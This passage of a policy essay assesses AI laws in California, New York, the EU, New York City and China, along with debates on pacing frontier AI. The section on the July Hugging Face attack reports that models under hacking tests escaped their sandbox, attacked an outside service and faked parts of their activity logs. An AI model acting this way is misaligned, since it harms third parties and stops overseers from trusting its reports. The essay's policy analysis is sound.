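| Risk assessment and safeguards | EU duties on the most capable models | Only if a regulator orders it |
| Independent audit | New York City's law on hiring software | Only if the employer has no audit; a bad result doesn't count |
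| Disclosure | California's Senate Bill 53 | No, though breaking a published rule can bring a fine |

Whether a product can go on sale before an official acts matters more than how long the rules are. A filing rule keeps the product off the market until an official acts, while a law on risk assessment or disclosure allows the sale unless an official blocks it, which takes staff, evidence and often a court case.

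### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law written for frontier models. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risks, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The act also protects some employees who report dangers.

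The company has 15 days to tell the same office about a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check it, rather than setting a level of safety that a model must reach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains this as an attempt to avoid two risks. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. The approach is sensible while nobody knows which precautions work, but it depends on companies disclosing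 the right things and on somebody checking, both of which came into question within seven months.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

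According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. But OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

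The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI may be right about what its staff meant when they wrote the framework, but it published the clarification in the safety report released with the model. Anyone relying on the framework before the launch would have had only the disputed wording. A law that enforces a company's own rules gives the company a reason to write them loosely. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

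The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome had become public by early December 2026. There is no sign that OpenAI changed or withdrew the model because of the complaint, so the grade is *no effect*.

### An attack that nobody had to report

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test of the law. OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could hack with their usual safety filters off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

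OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Most of the act's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators narrowed some of them late in the process to events that "actually result in harm". Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour and requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, a stricter official could have argued that this category applied.

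Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the act exempts the reports from California's public records law. The office's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Older laws have got more out of OpenAI than laws written for AI have. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) told the company to preserve its records, warning that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy statutes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on 29 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident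 notices* (Duball) adds that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers at the same time.

In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reveals that the company had admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents, and of failing to follow its own internal policies. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

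The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53, because the unfair-competition law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. But the choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 offers only a civil penalty, and Bonta is asking for an injunction that could change how OpenAI tests its models.

SB 53 gets the grade *disclosed only* because companies now publish frameworks and reports under it. No company is publicly known to have held back or changed a model because of the law.

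### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On about 22 August, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. According to a Korean news report by 김 (2026), *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to watch for models that get round security controls during training or testing and leak other organisations' confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

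OpenAI had taken the opposite position a year earlier. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to argue against any AI rules that could drive start-ups out of California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also donated heavily to Leading the Future, a political fund that wants federal rules to replace state ones.

The break-in probably caused the change of position, since the proposals closely describe that accident. They would also cost OpenAI little, because it had already extended its monitoring after July. A new law would mainly impose the same expense on its competitors. The proposals could still be good, but they are much narrower than what Newsom's advisers now want.

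On 18 November, Newsom's government recommended that the state set minimum standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and release. Under these recommendations, officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature agreed, California could stop a model for the first time. But the recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January.

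### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers must also register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

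The shorter deadline would help officials respond to an incident, but they still wouldn't have received a report of the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a definition of incidents that, like California's, depends largely on death or injury. The reports are also exempt from New York's public records law.

New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Kathy Hochul said the state might later require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

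### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is much broader. Its first bans took effect in February 2025 and prohibit, among other things, AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, and facial recognition databases built by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

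It is difficult to find products that these bans removed, because companies seldom announce that they have dropped something illegal, and some had dropped the practice before it was banned. HireVue, an American firm that sells software for video job interviews, stopped analysing applicants' faces years before the ban, after criticism from researchers and a privacy group. In such cases, the law mainly prevents companies from resuming the practice.

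Since August 2025 the act has also required companies that release general-purpose models to document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

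A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. It must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. The code has much the same weakness as the safety frameworks, because the safety chapter allows a company to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but lets the company write the criteria.

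Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to restrict an AI model or order the company to withdraw it. No American state has that power over a frontier model. The office can also demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By December it had held these powers for only four months, less time than European regulators usually need for one investigation.

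Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe, but the AI Act was rarely the main reason. In June 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features for European iPhones until the following April, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta kept models that handle images out of the EU that summer, citing unpredictable regulation. Its dispute with European regulators at the time was about training on personal data.

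When OpenAI launched Sora, its video generator, in December 2024, it left out the EU, Britain and Switzerland, then added the EU and Britain less than three months later. Neither Britain nor Switzerland had an AI Act, so fear of the EU's act can't explain the whole exclusion. OpenAI also made all these decisions before the act's duties on general-purpose models began. Privacy and competition law probably caused most of the delay.

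The part of the act that would affect the most launches doesn't apply yet. Companies that sell AI for hiring, lending, education or policing will have to manage its risks, check their data, provide for human oversight and confirm that the system complies before they sell it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May the agreement that banned undressing tools postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

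### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on whether companies obey an AI law comes from New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Employers who use software to score or rank job applicants must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants that the software is being used.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the city's law only requires the employer to publish the ratio, not to stop using the software.

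For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18, under 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

That doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law. The city's rules cover software only if it largely replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no posted audit may have no such software, may have decided that its software is exempt because a recruiter briefly checks the result, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues named their paper after this problem. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That may mean hiring software is fairer than critics think, but employers with bad results also had an obvious reason to decide that the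 law didn't apply to them.

New York City did little to check whether companies were following its law on hiring software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

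Relying on complaints was a mistake, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved. The comptroller urged the department to look for violations more actively. Nobody appears to have repeated Wright's count, so it isn't clear whether more employers now comply. The grade is *disclosed only* for the 18 employers and probably *no effect* for most of the others.

### Filing before release in China

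China does make companies wait to release AI services. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover public services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The company must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Provincial officials review the application before the national office does.

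A technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions and answer at least 95 per cent of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

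The rules delayed some early products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited it to invited users until 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. The rules also changed what chatbots say. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", so developers have to train or filter their models to avoid criticism of the state.

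It is much less clear whether users are any safer. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, but the regulator doesn't publish test results or its reasons for rejecting an application. The rules don't apply to research, internal use or services offered only abroad, so a company can train a model that is good at cyberattacks and use it privately without filing it under these rules.

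Defenders of pre-release review can point to China, where the regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Alibaba and DeepSeek have become leading developers of open models under this system, so reviewing products before release evidently doesn't have to destroy an industry. But China's system also shows that officials can use this power to hold back chatbots that criticise them, not only unsafe ones.

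### How laws lose force before they start

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, calling the dangers "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. He vetoed it that September.

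The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53 without the audits or the shutdown requirement. Lobbying weakened the new bill further, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Late amendments narrowed the definition of an incident, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. They also let companies withhold their assessments of internally used models from the public, which became important when an unreleased model was involved in the July attack.

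New York followed a similar course. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul agreed to a version modelled on SB 53 that dropped the ban and had smaller fines.

Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in 2024. It would have required companies that built or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked for changes. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that relies mostly on notices and human review and is due to take effect in January 2027.

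The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, which the Senate rejected that July by 99 votes to 1. The Federal Communications Commission then suggested that it might override the laws, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in objecting, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

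Companies also sue to block AI laws. Three days before a California law on disclosing training data took effect, xAI asked a federal court to block it, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Companies may strongly resist even laws that only require disclosure.

### Were the laws premature?

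Newsom argued that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and a smaller model might do as much damage. This objection is more serious than the charge that the bill dealt in science fiction, and it also applies to SB 53. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

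Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, said SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the bill's text partly supports him. Companies would have had to report a model acting on its own, or a serious failure of its controls, if this increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died. But a report would have come after the attack. To prevent it, an auditor would have had to notice the flaw in OpenAI's test environment that the company's own engineers had missed.

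Two members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna wants a federal regulator instead. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but Congress has not passed one, so in practice the choice has been between state law and no law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This similarity makes the common complaint about a patchwork of conflicting rules weaker here than elsewhere.

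Supporters of stricter law see that similarity as a danger. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation warns against copying the act nationally. It wants federal agencies to set standards and companies to have a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

The argument about cost is strongest when a law is broad. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years because the rules were unclear. They had a point, since companies couldn't design high-risk systems to meet technical standards that weren't ready. Colorado's original law would have applied to many employers and lenders with no AI specialists. By contrast, SB 53's full requirements apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, most of which had already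 published a safety framework voluntarily.

Waiting also has a downside, because a state needs time to set up a system for checking companies. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing SB 1047 would have advanced California's AI policy by about two years. Newsom did not sign laws to register AI auditors and recognise independent verification organisations until 2026, and technology trade associations opposed the second law. If the legislature makes audits compulsory next year, the state will still have to find enough qualified people to do them.

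## Do inside pressure and outside law strengthen or weaken each other?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several companies were already doing voluntarily, so inside reform gave legislators a practice to copy. But the two approaches also compete. People who want to limit harm from AI have to choose between working for a developer and campaigning for a law, and a company can cite its own safeguards as a reason not to pass one.

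### The case for working inside

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes one of the fullest cases for inside reform in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how developers build it, so a careful company can make the whole industry safer by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For instance, when recruits choose Anthropic over other companies because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies. He says the companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

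Insiders know things that outsiders learn late or never. OpenAI's testers disliked the flattering ChatGPT update before the public used it, but managers overruled them, so knowing early didn't help. There is better evidence that companies copy one another. By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. But these frameworks let each company judge its own safety, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an example other companies could also follow.

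Critics think this influence isn't worth the harm that comes with it. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up the race to superintelligence. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others without leading.

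Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic, so any estimate of the net effect is a guess. The criticism applies more to some jobs than to others. An engineer who makes training faster probably speeds up the race far more than one who tests for dangerous behaviour. But safety work can speed it up too, because a good filter may let a company release a model it would otherwise have held back.

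Respected researchers may also make a company look more responsible than it is. Partly for this reason, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has criticised safety researchers for joining AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares. The worry is reasonable, but researchers who leave can use their credibility to criticise the company. People listened to Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 because he had led its Superalignment team.

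### When objectors leave

Another criticism is that AI companies end up with staff who don't object. People who think the work is too dangerous rarely apply, and those who come to think so often resign.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers listen more if they fear that people will leave. But the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, which weakens the complaints. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and reasoned that the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to the roads.

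Suppose ten reviewers vote on a launch and six oppose it. If three of the six resign in protest, the next vote is four to three in favour, even if managers hire no replacements. Something similar may have happened at Google, where Alex Turner and Andreas Kirsch left over the company's military contract. Google kept the contract, and DeepMind had two fewer employees to oppose the next one.

Staying doesn't help if the person who objects never speaks up. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described an "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials kept quiet about the war to save their influence for a later argument, then kept quiet again when that argument came. Resigning makes more sense for someone who has already lost the argument inside and can tell the public something new. A joint threat to resign can be better than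 either, because nobody has to leave if it works. OpenAI's staff used such a threat to bring back Sam Altman in 2023.

### Why one company may not stop alone

Supporters of legislation argue that only a law can bind every competitor at once. A simple example shows why that might matter. Companies A and B each choose between restraint, which means taking the time to make a model safe, and racing. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

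| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather hold back together, which is worth 3 to each, than race together, which is worth 1. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading developers.

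A promise alone doesn't change these numbers, but a penalty does. Suppose a law costs any company that races 2 points:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each company now does better by restraining itself, whatever the other does. Any expected penalty above 1 would be enough, so if regulators catch only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

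The law also has to apply to both companies. If B operates in a country without such a rule, B still gains by racing, and A alone loses ground by holding back. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, makes this argument about China. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he is right about the lead, his argument is much stronger against a year-long pause than a month-long one.

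The table may also overstate how much a company loses by acting alone. OpenAI delayed Astra by a few weeks and stayed among the leaders. Sacks argues that companies already have a selfish reason to be careful, since they face "massive product-liability exposure" if a product enables a damaging cyberattack. Lawsuits would then be the penalty in the example. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Sacks prefers liability to an approval system, and that stricter European liability rules start on 9 December.

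Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability alone is a poor safeguard against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

### Is law too slow, too friendly to big companies or too quickly outdated?

Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may need to act. He says safety advocates, including Anthropic, settled for measures such as transparency laws because stronger ones seemed out of reach.

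Governments can move much faster when they already have the power to act. In June 2026 the White House forced Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market for a few weeks. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, it had to use export-control law because there was no law specific to AI safety. A law giving an agency similar powers over dangerous models might take years to pass, but the agency could then use it within days. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, argue that it is too early to give up on legislation, even though some people expect AI to start building its own successors by next summer.

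Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. SB 53 is weak evidence of this, because its heaviest duties fall only on large companies. The accusation fits OpenAI's proposals for a stronger California law better, since OpenAI's competitors would bear most of the burden. A company's potential advantage is a reason to examine its proposal closely, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

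According to an analysis in Lawfare, many state and federal bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, and their definitions may not fit future models. Within seven months, SB 53's definition of an incident failed to cover the Hugging Face attack. Voluntary rules also become outdated. Anthropic's safety framework didn't mention cyber operations when the company restricted Mythos. But a company can rewrite its rules in a week, while a legislature may need another year. An agency with the power to update technical standards would be faster than a legislature, and its standards would be harder for a company to ignore than the company's own policy.

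### How the threat of a law changes companies

Companies often restrain themselves because they expect a law. Private groups agree more readily when a government could impose something worse, a situation the political scientist Fritz Scharpf described as bargaining in the "shadow of hierarchy."

Suppose a company thinks a law that would cost it $100 million has a 40 per cent chance of passing. Its expected cost is $40 million. If a voluntary safeguard costs $15 million and halves the chance of the law, the expected total falls to $35 million, so the company should adopt the safeguard. But if the law had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, doing nothing would cost $10 million on average, which is less than the price of the safeguard, so the safeguard would not be worth buying.

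In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett tested whether the threat of new rules led American factories to cut their toxic releases. They estimated the threat in each state from membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut releases more where membership was higher. The measure is indirect, since conservation groups could also have shamed companies into acting. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that the threat of legislation helped bring about voluntary agreements in Europe's plastics and paper industries.

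Some of the AI cases fit the same pattern. X began filtering Grok's images when it risked being blocked in whole countries. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, at a time when the White House was unlikely to complain.

A law can also help staff who already want to act. If a safety engineer can say that a launch would be illegal, and not just unwise, managers have a reason to call a lawyer. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found evidence of this when they interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers said that federal enforcement and laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches had made executives take their work more seriously. The officers had an incentive to sound influential, but their explanation is plausible.

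There is much less evidence about AI. No safety team is publicly known to have stopped a launch by citing SB 53. Lawyers can also help managers go ahead with a product. OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing about the wording of its framework, and Meta's legal staff approved the rules that let chatbots flirt with children.

Voluntary measures can also make a law less likely. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran survey experiments on environmental policy with members of the public, activists and government officials, and found that modest voluntary steps by companies could reduce support for mandatory rules. A company therefore has a reason to do just enough to make a law seem unnecessary, which may be much less than the law would have required.

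### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 a large group of insiders asked for an outside constraint on their own industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement they signed, says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems then improve faster than people can understand or control them, society "may need the option to buy time". But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole field. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

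The signatories did not ask anyone to pause at that point. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that those he had spoken to wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. Nolan explains that a neutral body would have to verify that every company had slowed.

The statement doesn't specify the tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz points to research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggesting that an outsider with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. Inspectors might use this to rerun a sample of a company's work and check that its computers did what it reported. They would still need a way to find any computers the company had not declared.

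SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day the statement appeared. The number reached 1,224 the next day and 1,376 by mid-August, according to Mowshowitz and Deseret News (2026) respectively. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count quoted by Mowshowitz, which took staff numbers from LinkedIn, gives an idea of how support varied:

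| Company | Staff | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. So, unlike the Project Maven petition, the statement was not a protest against management. It shows that many AI company employees are worried about their work, but not that they would oppose an employer who disagreed with them. At least a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names, so some evidently saw a risk in signing.

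Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed with part of the criticism but thought many of the signers would not have signed stronger wording.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, but this letter was trying to change government policy. The signatories could have threatened to stop work on automated AI research until the tools existed, but did not. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that public statements by credible experts give officials cover to act. Both may be right, since cover helps only officials who already want to act.

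### Washington's response

President Trump did not want to slow AI development, but on 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps for pacing it. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

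The next day Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and on 14 September he called the companies' concerns a hoax. Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were frightened but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said much the same on Fox News, according to the Chinese report *白宫反问AI公司* (凤凰网, 2026). Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

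Sacks and Kratsios had a point about short delays, which companies can evidently manage. But they did not address the signatories' main argument, that a company which slows down for long will fall behind those that don't. The companies may also need permission to slow down together. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American competition lawyers feared a joint slowdown could be an illegal agreement between competitors. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked for an exemption. Existing law may therefore discourage the voluntary restraint that the White House was recommending.

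*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The United States also agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents. These steps could help governments notice a problem, but they don't give them a way to slow the whole field.

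Congress has not passed a law on pacing either. In November Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI safety law and treat self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei also called for a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Without those conditions, a weak federal law could replace stronger state laws and give companies a defence in court.

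The grade for the July statement is *no effect* so far, because no company is known to have changed a product in response to it. The statement may have made Anthropic's later voluntary measures more likely, but the company also had the Hugging Face attack and its own research to consider.

One of those measures shows how much competition may limit what a company does alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.
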